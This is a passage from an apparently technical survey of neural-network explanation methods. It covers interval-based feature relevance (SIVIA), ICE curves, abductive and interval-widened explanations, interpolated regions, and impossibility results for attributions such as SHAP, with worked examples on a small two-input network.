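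A black background pixel has the lowest possible value, −1. If the score rises steadily as the pixel brightens, every value qualifies and R is about 0. If the score falls steadily, only the present value qualifies and R is about 1. The size of the fall doesn't affect R as long as the resolution is fine enough to detect it, so a pixel that can lower the score by a millionth gets the same R as one that can lower it by a half.

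The small network shows the same effect. If the band starts at the present output, x2 can stay at 0.5 or take any higher value, so its R is 0.75. Its R would still be 0.75 if the weight on x2 were 0.02 instead of 2. When a feature has a steady effect, this version of R measures only the share of its possible values that would give a lower score than the present one.

A distant background pixel with a tiny negative effect could therefore appear white. This would explain the unexpected pixels, although Adam and Likas did not test it. The explanation may apply less to images that the network scored at 1. For those, they used a band of 0.9999 to 1, which is wide enough that a pixel with a very small effect gets an R of 0.

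They may have chosen narrow bands because a wide one, such as 0.8 to 1, would probably give most pixels an R of 0. A single pixel among 784 rarely changes a confident score much.

The match between the maps and the digits is also weak evidence that the maps are faithful, since an edge detector would highlight the same outlines. Adam and Likas did not run the random-weights test that Adebayo and colleagues had proposed.

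### What the guarantee covers

Adam and Likas call their results a "reliable estimation" of the basis for the classifier's decision. The claim is justified for the range itself, because SIVIA guarantees its inner and outer enclosures.

This guarantee partly extends to R. With a tolerance of 0.001, the inner enclosure for x1 in the small network gives an R of 0.549 and the outer one gives 0.548, so the exact R must lie between these two. Adam and Likas count only the confirmed values, so if any values are confirmed, their R is never too low. A coarser search can make it noticeably too high. With a tolerance of 0.1, the R of x1 would be 0.563.

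The choice of band matters much more. The next table gives R for the small network at (0.25, 0.5), where the output is 0.953.

| Output band | R of x1 | R of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.548 | 0.347 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.650 | 0.549 |
| 0.95 to 1 | 0.743 | 0.736 |
| Present output to 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

All of these values are exact, yet x2 goes from irrelevant to as relevant as x1. At other inputs, changing the band can reverse the ranking. At (0.4, 0.5), R is 0.375 for x1 and 0.300 for x2 with a band of 0.5 to 1. With a band of 0.8 to 1, R is 0.548 for x1 and 0.647 for x2.

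Adam and Likas acknowledge that the user chooses the width of the band based on what they want to learn. When decisions depend on a fixed threshold, such as when a lender approves applicants who score above 0.7, the threshold provides a natural band. Otherwise, an analyst should report R for several bands.

R also depends on the range the analyst allows each feature. If x1 could run from −2 to 2, the same values would keep the decision but would make up a smaller share of the range, and its R would rise from 0.548 to 0.774. When the range comes from the smallest and largest values in the data, one unusual case can change a feature's relevance for every other case.

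R counts all values within the range equally, even those that never occur. No flower in the iris data has a petal between 1.9 and 3.0 centimetres long, but this gap makes up 19% of the range for petal length.

### The same slice as a curve

A simpler way to study one feature at a time is to plot the model's prediction as that feature varies. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which do this for a particular case while holding its other features fixed. Drawing an ICE curve requires only queries to the model, while SIVIA needs the model's weights to compute intervals.

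Goldstein et al. designed ICE curves to improve on partial dependence plots, which average the curves of all cases. In one simulated example, a feature raises the prediction for about half of the cases and lowers it for the rest, so the average is nearly flat although the feature matters in every case. They also suggest drawing one curve per feature for a single new case, to show how sensitive its prediction is to each.

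These are the same one-feature slices that Adam and Likas search. For x1 in the small network, the logit curve is tent-shaped, with a peak of 5 at x1 = 0. The qualifying values are those where the logit is above 1.386, and R is the share of the range where it is below. Adam and Likas do not mention this connection. They cite Goldstein and colleagues only for partial dependence plots, which they list among the global methods.

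The curve shows most of what R leaves out, including the size and direction of each effect, and a reader can apply any band to it afterwards. Goldstein and colleagues also plot the curve's slope and mark the case's actual value on the curve.

Unlike a plotted curve, SIVIA proves what happens between the plotted points. This matters when a qualifying range contains narrow gaps or isolated values, as some did in the iris network with eight hidden neurons. For a smoother network, a finely drawn curve would usually give almost the same R. The most useful display would probably use the curve to show size and direction, and SIVIA's boxes to show the edges with certainty.

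Neither approach solves the problem of unrealistic inputs. Goldstein and colleagues note that every point on a curve other than the actual case is an extrapolation. They trained a neural network to predict the quality of about 5,000 Portuguese white wines. For many wines low in alcohol, the predicted quality fell as pH rose and then increased, but no low-alcohol wines in the data had a pH in the range where predicted quality increased. The network had probably carried over a trend from stronger wines. SIVIA could prove exactly where the increase crosses a threshold, but the result would apply to kinds of wine that were not in the data.

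### Values that are safe only one at a time

The range of each feature assumes that the others stay fixed. In the small network, x1 can rise to 0.4517 if x2 stays at 0.5, and x2 can fall to −0.3069 if x1 stays at 0.25. If both changes happen together, the probability is 0.443, which is outside the band of 0.8 to 1, and the classifier no longer assigns the input to the class.

The current logit of 3 is 1.614 above the limit of 1.386. Each range allows its feature to lower the logit by that full margin. If two features are at their limits, the logit falls by twice the margin, to −0.227. The total fall is the margin multiplied by the number of features at their limits.

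An input with both features inside their ranges is therefore not always safe. About 14% of such combinations give a probability below 0.8, although only about 0.3% reverse the decision. Some combinations with a feature outside its range, such as (0.55, 0.9), are still safe.

One-feature ranges can also miss every input that a decision depends on. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs "yes" if either of two inputs is active. When both are active, each has an R of 0, even though the decision depends entirely on these two inputs.

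Statisticians have long criticised studies that vary one factor at a time. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) gives a geometric argument against them. If the possible combinations of factors form a cube with the starting point at its centre, varying one factor at a time never leads outside the largest ball that fits inside the cube. With two factors, the ball is a circle that covers 79% of a square, but with ten it fills only 0.25% of the cube.

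*Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), an article in the university magazine UABDivulga, expresses the same result as 99.75% of combinations being left unexplored. It also reports Andrea Saltelli's finding that 96% of the sensitivity analyses published in 2014 had this kind of flaw. Its example of what such analyses can miss is a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs.

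According to the article, varying one factor at a time gives good results if the model is linear. This is true for measuring effects, which add up in a linear model, but not for finding safe ranges. Even in a linear model, two changes that would each keep the decision can together reverse it.

Interval arithmetic can also prove that a decision holds when several features change together. Csendes, Balogh and colleagues, in *Adversarial Example Free Zones for Specific Inputs and Neural Networks*, look for rectangles of pixels in MNIST digits that can take any values at once without changing the network's answer. The rectangles they proved safe contained between 88 and 190 of the 784 pixels, and ten images took about half an hour in total. Such a rectangle gives less detail about each pixel than a relevance map, but it guarantees that no combination of changes within it alters the answer.

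### Comparisons and later work

Adam and Likas did not compare R with any other explanation method or try it on a deep network, and they name both as future work. They describe their results as similar in kind to those of LRP and sensitivity analysis but offer no measurements to support this.

*Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) introduced EVA, which also uses guaranteed bounds but changes all the features together. EVA bounds how far another class's score could rise above the predicted class's score for any input within a fixed distance of the original. It then repeats the calculation with one feature, or a group of features, held at its original value. If this greatly lowers the bound, the feature or group is important.

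Suppose each feature of the small network can move by up to 0.5 from (0.25, 0.5). The logit is lowest at x1 = 0.75 and x2 = 0, where it is −2. With x1 held fixed, the lowest logit is 2, so the importance of x1 is 2 − (−2) = 4. With x2 held fixed, the lowest logit is −1, so the importance of x2 is −1 − (−2) = 1. EVA can also find the direction of an effect by considering only increases or only decreases. Fel and colleagues use this to show, for example, where to add or remove ink to turn a 4 into a 9.

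The guarantee applies to each bound but not to the importance score, which is the difference between two bounds. Simple interval arithmetic would put the lowest logit of the small network at −4 instead of −2, because it treats the two hidden neurons as independent. The importance of x1 would then be 6 instead of 4.

Fel and colleagues compared EVA with ten other methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients. On MNIST, EVA had the best results in three of four tests. One of these measures how quickly the class score falls when the most important parts of the image are replaced. EVA scored 0.089 and the next best method scored 0.185, where lower is better. EVA also did well on CIFAR-10 photographs. These tests have the same weaknesses as other removal tests, including that the results depend on what replaces the removed parts.

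Tighter bounds clearly improved EVA's results. On another of the MNIST tests, which measures how well importance predicts changes in the score, EVA reached 0.428 with the tightest combination of bounding techniques but only 0.222 with interval arithmetic alone, less than the 0.378 for plain gradients. Adam and Likas also use plain interval arithmetic, but SIVIA compensates for wide intervals by splitting them.

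For the larger ImageNet photographs, Fel and colleagues had to give up the guarantee. They estimated the range of values in a late layer of the network by sampling and computed bounds only from that layer onward. This version of EVA came first in one of four tests and took 6,454 seconds to produce 100 explanations.

The main difficulty for R on such images would be the number of features. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so at 37 evaluations each, one explanation would take about 5.6 million runs of a large network. Most of the results would probably be close to 0 with a wide band, because a single pixel seldom decides how a network classifies a photograph. Intervals also usually widen as they pass through more layers, so SIVIA would have to cut each feature's range more finely, though still in only one dimension.

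Other researchers do not seem to have taken up R since 2023. Nasiotis, whose thesis Adam helped to supervise, used SIVIA to study how well classifiers generalise rather than which features matter. Ochnio and de Angelis (2025) propose another interval-based sensitivity measure, use it to rank the parameters of a trained network, and compare it with an established statistical method. Work on explaining individual decisions has moved towards conditions on several features at once, as in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025), which provides guarantees for whole areas of the input space.

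## 2023 to 2026: Ranges and regions that hold for several features at once

Adam and Likas's ranges cannot be combined, because each assumes the other features keep their present values. Covering changes in several features at once requires a sufficient explanation, which is a condition on the features that guarantees the same class for every input that meets it. Thrun's rules for the robot arm already had this form. Researchers in automated reasoning returned to it from 2018, with far better solvers. They began with conditions that hold some features at exact values and leave the rest free. Later work widened these values into intervals, then replaced the intervals with regions that can have slanted edges.

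These methods usually guarantee the predicted class, so the analyst does not have to choose an output band. The calculations for the small network still use the band of 0.8 to 1 (a logit of at least 1.386) so that the results can be compared with the one-feature ranges.

### Freeing features one by one

In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) compute what later papers call an abductive explanation. This is a set of features whose current values guarantee the class, whatever values the other features take. The set is also minimal, so letting any one of its features vary would break the guarantee.

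The algorithm starts with every feature fixed and goes through the features in some order:

1. Free the next feature, along with those freed earlier.
2. Check whether any input that agrees with the features still fixed gets a different class.
3. If no such input exists, leave the feature free. If one does, fix the feature again and keep it in the explanation.

For the small network at (0.25, 0.5), the logit can fall to −3 if x1 is freed and to 0 if x2 is freed. Both values are below 1.386, so the explanation keeps both features fixed and covers only the original input. With a band of 0.5 to 1, x2 could be freed, because the lowest logit would be 0, exactly at the band's lower limit. If x1 were 0.05, fixing it alone would be enough even for the narrower band, because changing x2 could not lower the logit below 1.6.

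The method can also handle decisions for which either of two features is enough, where one-feature ranges fail. Ignatiev and colleagues describe a classifier that returns class 1 if at least one of two numbers is positive, and an input in which both are positive. The deletion algorithm frees the first number, cannot then free the second, and so returns the second as the explanation.

### The query to the solver

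Step 2 covers infinitely many inputs at once. Ignatiev and colleagues translate the network exactly into a mixed-integer linear program rather than bounding its output with interval arithmetic. Such a program is a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables can only be 0 or 1.

For a ReLU neuron with weighted sum t, the translation introduces two nonnegative numbers, y and s, with t = y − s. A 0-or-1 variable forces either y or s to be zero, which makes y the neuron's output. A last constraint requires the network to output a different class. The solver searches for values that satisfy all the constraints, and if it proves that none exist, the feature can stay free.

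Like Thrun's backward phase, this translation preserves the link between the small network's two hidden neurons. But each switch has two settings, so each extra neuron can double the number of combinations, and the running time can grow exponentially.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 12 data sets with 9 to 32 features, using networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The average explanation took less than a second to compute and kept about 60% of the features. Explanations varied greatly in size, ranging from one feature to all 14 on one data set.

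A minimal explanation may not be the smallest one, since a different set with fewer features may also work. Searching for the smallest is much harder. On three of the data sets, the search did not finish within half an hour, and where it did finish, the explanations it found were usually only slightly smaller than the minimal ones.

Images were much more demanding. For networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons that distinguished two handwritten digits, one explanation took about 53 seconds and kept 64% of the pixels (about 500 of 784) on average.

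### Dependence on the order

When a decision has several minimal explanations, the order in which the algorithm goes through the features determines which one it finds. Ignatiev and colleagues first went through the pixels from top left to bottom right. The algorithm freed most of the pixels at the top of the image, because it could still rely on those below, and kept the ones at the bottom. The resulting explanation was correct but gave little idea of why the image showed a 1 or a 3. Starting with the pixels furthest from the centre, or with the dark ones, gave different but equally correct explanations of the same decision.

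They suggest trying several orders to find an explanation that is easier to interpret. This is reasonable for presentation, but it brings back the problem of judging saliency maps by eye. An order that starts at the edges of the image will tend to leave an explanation in the middle, whatever the network relies on. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation partly reflects the analyst's expectations.

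Some features appear in the explanation whatever the order. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) uses the known result that every abductive explanation includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the class if they vary while the others stay fixed. A feature that can change the class by itself is therefore in every abductive explanation. In the example with two positive numbers, neither number can change the class by itself, which is why the algorithm may return either one.

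### Widening values into intervals

An abductive explanation fixes its features at exact values. Izza and colleagues point out that a patient's height of exactly 1.825 metres is less informative than a height between 1.75 and 1.84 metres. Their "inflated" explanation replaces each fixed value in an abductive explanation with a set of values. For a numerical feature, the algorithm raises the upper limit in small steps until a query fails, goes back one step, and then lowers the lower limit in the same way. Every query lets the features already widened take any value in their new intervals, so the intervals hold for all the features at once.

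Izza and colleagues use a rule for student grades as an example. The score is the larger of a research project mark and a weighted sum of 30% quiz, 60% exam and 10% homework. A score from 7 up to, but not including, 9 earns a B. A student with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project scores 8. The abductive explanation for the B is that the quiz mark is 5 and the project mark is 8. Widening these values in steps of 0.2 gives the inflated explanation that the quiz mark is between 0 and 6.6 and the project mark is between 7 and 8.8. Any student in those ranges gets a B, whatever their exam and homework marks. Izza and colleagues write that considering the features in another order would give a different abductive explanation. In this example it would not, because changing either the quiz mark or the project mark alone could raise the grade to an A.

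The order in which features are widened matters when widening one leaves less room to widen another. In the small network, widening x1 first gives |x1| up to 0.4517, the same as its one-feature range. At that limit the logit has no margin left, so x2 can rise to 1 but cannot fall below 0.5. Widening x2 first lets it fall to −0.3069, but then |x1| cannot exceed 0.25. The first box contains 35% of the inputs that keep the output in the band, and the second contains 50%. Even the best possible box, with |x1| up to 0.288 and x2 from −0.153 to 1, contains only 51%.

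Izza and colleagues tested random forests, where computing an inflated explanation took about seven seconds on average. A forest compares each feature with a finite list of thresholds, so the algorithm only has to try the intervals between them. A neural network has no such list, so the algorithm has to widen each interval in steps. Small steps require many queries, while a large step can overshoot the limit and leave the interval narrower than it could be.

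*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) introduces Onestep, a method that finds the upper limit of a range without moving towards it in steps. It uses a solver to find the smallest value above the present one at which the class can change, and sets the limit just below it. Every value up to that limit is safe because Onestep searches among the inputs that change the class, whereas Lu and colleagues searched among those that give the desired output. Unlike SIVIA, Onestep cannot find further safe values beyond a gap.

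Their second method, Twostep, is meant to reduce the effect of the order in which features are widened. It first widens each feature's range only part of the way, for example half, and then widens them all again as far as possible. For the small network, starting with x1 and going halfway in the first step gives a box with |x1| up to 0.401 and x2 from 0.298 to 1. This box contains 43% of the qualifying inputs, compared with 35% for Onestep in the same order.

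They compared the two methods on 12 data sets, using networks with one hidden layer and as many hidden neurons as features. The largest average gain was on a data set of glass samples, where an explanation covered an average of 2.52 samples instead of 1.46. On the iris data, coverage rose from about 20 flowers to 23. But on the five data sets with 13 to 34 features, average coverage stayed between 1.00 and 1.07 with either method. A box that covers only the case it was computed for may still contain many possible inputs, but it is of little use for explaining the other cases in the data.

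### Regions of any shape

The small network's output stays in the band exactly when 8|x1| − 2·x2 ≤ 2.614. The limit on x1 depends on x2, so no single box can describe the full set of these inputs. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* allows any logical formula as an explanation, including inequalities that combine several features, provided that every input satisfying the formula gets the class being explained.

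The paper finds such formulas by Craig interpolation, a technique from logic. Given two contradictory statements, this technique produces a third, called the interpolant, that follows from the first, contradicts the second, and uses only variables that appear in both. Here the first statement gives the input's feature values. The second describes the network and states that its output is a different class from the one it gave this input. The two statements share only the feature variables, so the interpolant is a condition on the features alone. The input meets this condition, and every input that meets it gets the same class.

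A solver builds the interpolant from its proof that the two statements conflict. In the small network, for positive x1, the output leaves the band only if 8·x1 − 2·x2 is above 2.614. This expression equals 1 at the present input, so an interpolant can set a limit anywhere from 1 to 2.614. With a limit of 1, the region contains only inputs whose logit is at least 3, its present value, while a limit of 2.614 extends the region to the true edge. Interpolation algorithms differ in how close to the edge they place the limit. Treating negative x1 in the same way can recover the whole region, though a solver's proof may lead to a smaller one.

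The paper compared the three forms of explanation on a network with 50 hidden neurons that predicts heart attack risk from 13 features. The data covered 303 patients. The table gives averages per explanation.

| Explanation | Features relaxed | Conditions in the formula | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Intervals | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Interpolated region | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

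The interpolated region needs only one call because it uses a single proof, whereas the other methods send separate queries for each feature. A feature is "relaxed" when the explanation no longer fixes it at its exact value. A relaxed feature is completely free in an abductive explanation but may still appear in dozens of inequalities in an interpolated region, so the figure of 100% does not mean that the region is larger. When the researchers compared interval and interpolated regions for the same patient, neither contained the other. They had also written the neural-network version of the interval method themselves and strictly limited the number of attempts to widen each feature, so a version allowed more attempts might do better.

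### Reading the formulas

Interpolation makes explanations harder to read, because a person can take in nine conditions on single features much more easily than 51 inequalities that each combine several features. For a network with 200 hidden neurons that recognises handwritten digits, three of the five interpolation algorithms gave formulas with an average of 209 inequalities. The algorithm that gives the largest regions averaged 67,330. The most conservative algorithm did not relax the constraint on any pixel, so its 927 conditions only described the original image.

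These numbers are close to the number of hidden neurons plus the number of rival classes, a pattern the paper does not discuss. The heart attack network has 50 hidden neurons and one rival class, for a total of 51, and the digit network has 200 neurons and nine rival classes, for a total of 209. A third network, for obesity, has 40 neurons and six rival classes, and its formulas averaged about 46 inequalities. The solver probably adds one condition for each neuron and one for each class it has to rule out. If so, an explanation of a larger network comes closer to restating the network than to summarising it.

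Many of the conditions are redundant. On the heart attack network, removing every unnecessary one reduced the average for one of the algorithms from 51 inequalities to 3.8, but increased the time from 0.04 seconds to about 17 seconds. This full reduction did not finish within the two-hour limit for the obesity data or the digits.

Another option is to explain only two features and hold the others at their current values. This gives up most of the guarantee, but the resulting region can be plotted in two dimensions and compared with the true boundary. For pairs such as age and cholesterol, these plots showed relationships that neither separate ranges nor boxes could express.

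A formula that is too long to read can still be useful if software can query it. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, report explanations of tens or even hundreds of megabytes. A program can use such a formula to find, in a few seconds, the darkest version of a digit image that is still inside the region. Comparing this version with the original shows how far the pixels can darken together while the class remains guaranteed. The reader sees one picture instead of the formula, but it shows only one point of the region.

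### Limits of scale

Interpolation scales well with the number of features but less well with the number of layers. *Space Explanations* compared it with VeriX, an earlier tool that computes abductive explanations for neural networks. When the digit images grew from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels, VeriX's running time rose steeply, while interpolation's stayed fairly stable. Adding hidden layers slowed interpolation more than it slowed VeriX.

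Kolárik and colleagues address this weakness. At a given input, each ReLU neuron is either active, with a positive output, or inactive, with an output of zero. One version of their method fixes every hidden neuron in its state at that input, which makes the problem much easier because neurons can no longer switch states. To keep the guarantee valid for the original network, it adds these states to the explanation as conditions. In the small network, the first hidden neuron is active at (0.25, 0.5) and the second is inactive. Fixing both restricts the explanation to positive x1 and excludes half of the full region.

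On real networks, fixing the neurons tended to enlarge the regions. For networks with one to four layers trained on heart attack data, every explanation found without fixed neurons lay inside its counterpart with all neurons fixed. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that interpolation generalises more easily from the simpler problem, and that the area in which the neurons keep their states is large enough not to limit the explanation. They compared only explanations from a cautious interpolation algorithm, which stays close to the input. With other algorithms, the regions often overlapped without one containing the other.

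They tested networks of up to 14 hidden layers for images and up to eight for medical data. The direct method of *Space Explanations* never finished on networks with more than four layers within the time limits of 5 to 15 minutes per explanation. The new methods could explain much deeper networks, although fixing every neuron still led to timeouts on some deep image networks. A hybrid version, which does not fix the neurons that change state between the input and a nearby input of another class, solved most of these cases. These networks were small, with 50 neurons per layer and so at most 700 hidden neurons. With 200 neurons per layer, only some of the methods could explain networks of every depth.

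Another way to save time is to explain a smaller network first. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), Bassan, Elboher and colleagues merge neurons that behave alike and use intervals to account for the error this causes. If a set of features is sufficient for the merged network, it is also sufficient for the original. If a counterexample shows that the set is not sufficient for the merged network, the algorithm tests whether it also changes the original network's prediction. If it doesn't, the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The table compares this approach with the standard one and with Anchors, a faster method that finds rules by sampling.

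| Images | Standard method (seconds) | With merged neurons (seconds) | Anchors (seconds) | Anchors explanations that were sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 207.8 | 122.0 | 0.56 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,838.2 | 1,180.5 | 1.17 | 3% |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 23,504 | 10,235 | 0.14 | 17% |

Merging neurons clearly helps, but explaining the classification of a traffic sign still takes nearly three hours. Anchors takes a fraction of a second, but most of its explanations have exceptions. It aims only for rules that nearly always hold, so one exception does not make a rule useless. It may be good enough for a developer who wants a rough idea of what a network relies on, but it cannot show that a rule has no exceptions.

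Bassan and colleagues also weaken the guarantee to make it achievable. They let the free features move only within a set distance of their current values, and this distance can change the explanation completely. In the small network, if each feature can move by 0.1, the logit cannot fall below 2, so neither feature needs fixing and the explanation is empty. At 0.25 the explanation is x1 alone, and over the full ranges it is both features. Like the output band, this distance should appear next to the result.

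When a solver runs out of time on a feature, the usual rule is to keep that feature in the explanation. This preserves the guarantee but adds features that may not matter. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) puts these undecided features in a separate group and lets them vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. In the paper's example with nine features, the standard method proves that six can vary safely and keeps the other three, one because it has a counterexample and two because the solver ran out of time. The new definition keeps four features, but three have counterexamples and only one is undecided.

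They also speed up the search by testing features in batches and reusing work from earlier queries. One of their networks has about 230,000 ReLU neurons, hundreds of times more than the networks of Kolárik and colleagues. For a digit image and a distance of 0.25, the standard explanation covered much of the image. The pixels with counterexamples covered only a small part and showed a recognisable change from one digit to another. However, the guarantee applies only within the chosen distance, and at this size the search leaves some pixels undecided, so the method cannot determine whether they matter.

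### What a region shows about direction

An abductive explanation gives no direction, since it lists only the features to hold fixed. A box gives the distance to each edge, but crossing an edge may not change the decision. In the small network, widening x1 first produces a box in which x2 cannot fall below its present value of 0.5. If x1 stays at 0.25, however, x2 can fall to −0.3069 before the output leaves the band. The edge is at 0.5 only because the algorithm had already given the whole margin to x1, but a reader could conclude from it that any decrease in x2 would take the output out of the band.

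The slanted edges of an interpolated region are more informative. In the condition 8|x1| − 2·x2 ≤ 2.614, raising x2 always makes the condition easier to meet, while raising x1 makes it harder if x1 is positive and easier if x1 is negative. At the edge, raising a positive x1 by 0.1 requires raising x2 by 0.4 to keep the condition true. A one-feature slope gives the same signs at one point, but the inequality shows where they apply and how far the features can move. In a formula with dozens of inequalities, raising a feature can make some easier to meet and others harder, so the direction of its overall effect may be hard to determine.

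One plot in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* shows a region near one patient, with the other 11 features fixed, that associates high heart attack risk with greater age and lower blood pressure. The paper says some of the relations it found resemble real-world ones, but doctors usually consider high blood pressure the danger. The region may still describe the network correctly near that patient. It guarantees what the network would predict, but a doctor would need other evidence before drawing any conclusion about blood pressure.

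## 2022 to 2026: Proofs of what feature attributions can reveal

Unlike a provable region, a feature attribution does not guarantee a network's answer throughout part of the input space, yet people often use attributions to draw conclusions about other inputs. For example, a loan applicant who sees a positive attribution for her income may conclude that a higher income would raise her score. Since 2022, researchers have proved several results about when an attribution can support such a conclusion. Most of the results are negative, and they depend on what the user already knows about the model.

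### Direction as a hypothesis test

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) treat the applicant's question as a statistical test. The user sees the attributions for one input and must decide, possibly with some randomness, whether raising a feature would raise the output. The hypothesis is that, with the other features fixed, the average output over a short distance above the feature's current value is higher than the average over the same distance below it.

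Two probabilities measure the quality of such a test: specificity, the probability of accepting the hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity, the probability of rejecting it when it is false. Bilodeau and colleagues take the lowest value of each over all the models that the user considers possible, so a test that works on most models but fails on one still scores poorly. Someone who ignores the attributions and always accepts has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both. The two add up to 1 for any kind of guessing, so a useful test needs a higher total.

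Their main theorem is that no test based on a complete and linear attribution method can have a total above 1. Complete attributions add up to the output minus a reference value. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution that its function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem assumes that some of the baseline or background values lie outside the small region around the input that the question concerns. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and their attributions do reveal the direction.

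### Opposite effects with the same attributions

The small network shows why the theorem holds. Its logit is the sum of 4 − 8|x1|, which depends only on x1, and 2·x2, which depends only on x2. For any such sum, a complete and linear method must give x1 the current value of its part minus that part's average over the baseline or background data. This attribution does not depend on the slope at the current input. One can therefore change the function far from the input to give the average any value, while leaving the function near the input unchanged.

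For example, suppose the x1 part becomes 8·ReLU(x1) − 4·ReLU(−x1) − 16·ReLU(x1 − 0.5), which takes three hidden neurons instead of two. This part rises from −4 at x1 = −1 to 4 at x1 = 0.5, then falls to 0 at x1 = 1. The table compares the two networks at (0.25, 0.5), with a uniform background for SHAP.

| | Original network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3 | 3 |
| SHAP value of x1 | +2 | +2 |
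| SHAP value of x2 | +1 | +1 |
| Slope for x1 | −8 | +8 |
| Logit if x1 falls to 0.15 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Logit if x1 rises to 0.35 | 2.2 | 3.8 |

A user who reads the positive SHAP value as advice to raise x1 would be right for the altered network but wrong for the original. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline happen to distinguish the two networks, giving x1 an attribution of −2 in the original and +2 in the altered one. But the attribution would stay at −2 under a different alteration, in which the x1 part falls from 4 at x1 = 0 to 1.2 at x1 = 0.15 and then rises by 8 per unit, passing through 2 at x1 = 0.25.

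Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any attribution and any behaviour near the input, some possible model has both. The common rule of judging a feature's effect by the sign of its attribution therefore has a worst-case sensitivity and specificity of 0, because either sign can occur with either effect. This does not mean that the sign is usually wrong.

An attribution of zero is just as ambiguous. Without the neuron ReLU(−x1), the x1 part of the original network has an average of 2, which is also its value at x1 = 0.25. SHAP then gives x1 an attribution of zero, although the slope is still −8. Mistaking a zero attribution for no effect could matter in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules for cancer trials had no effect on survival.

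Gradients avoid this problem because they do not depend on distant inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reveals whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. Their proposition limits these changes to one distance for all models, but the distance in their proof depends on the model. No single distance would work for every differentiable model, since a function can be flat at the input and turn steep within that distance.

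The paper also has a result about averages instead of worst cases, for simple models such as a·x² − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the slope is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1, which is positive only when a is above 2.5. The signs therefore disagree for about 30% of the models. The paper puts the error rate for this family between 25% and 50%. The proof of that range uses the condition that baseline values average zero, which is missing from the proposition.

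### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because training might produce only models for which attributions work well. They used five tabular data sets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in bacteria and the age of abalone) and three image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test cases per network. To find the true direction of a feature's effect, they moved that feature by up to a tenth of its range either way, in 20 steps, and compared the average output above and below its current value. A second task was to identify features to which the output was unusually sensitive.

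SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images. The authors suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for a slope to remain accurate over the whole distance tested.

The poor result for direction is probably due in part to the experiment's decision rule, which predicted an increase whenever the attribution exceeded a threshold, regardless of whether the feature was above or below its average. In the small network, x2 has a linear effect with a slope of 2. If x2 is −0.5, its SHAP value is −1, so the sign gives the wrong direction. Dividing −1 by x2's difference from its average, −0.5, recovers the correct slope, but the experiment did not try this correction. Ignoring the feature's position relative to its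 average would also help explain why integrated gradients generally did better with a baseline of each feature's minimum, which no feature value can fall below, than with a baseline of averages.

The experiment still tests a real practice, since researchers have read attributions this way in published work that the paper cites. The correction cannot fix the method in general, because the theorem covers every way of using the attributions at a known input, and the original and altered networks have the same input, average and SHAP values.

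### Asking the model directly

Someone who can query the model can test its behaviour directly instead of inferring it from an attribution, and two queries can be enough to find the direction of a feature's effect. With x2 at 0.5, the original network gives logits of 3.8 at x1 = 0.15 and 2.2 at x1 = 0.35. Suppose the user also knows that the logit never changes by more than 8 per unit of x1. Then the average logit over the 0.2 below the present value must be within 0.4 of 3.8, and the average over the 0.2 above must be within 0.4 of 2.2. The average is therefore higher below the present value than above it, so raising x1 lowers the logit.

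Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a related test of whether the output responds to a group of features at all. It tries random changes to those features and reports a response if any of them moves the output. If the output does not respond, the test never reports a response. If it does, the paper gives the probability of detecting it with n queries as

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − (2ε/(Lδ))^p)^n

Here p is the number of features, δ is how far each may move, ε is the smallest output change that counts, and L is the limit on how fast the output can change. In the paper's example, ten features can each move by 5%, the smallest output change that counts is 1%, and L = 1. A sensitivity of 90% then requires roughly 20,000 queries (about 22,000 by the formula).

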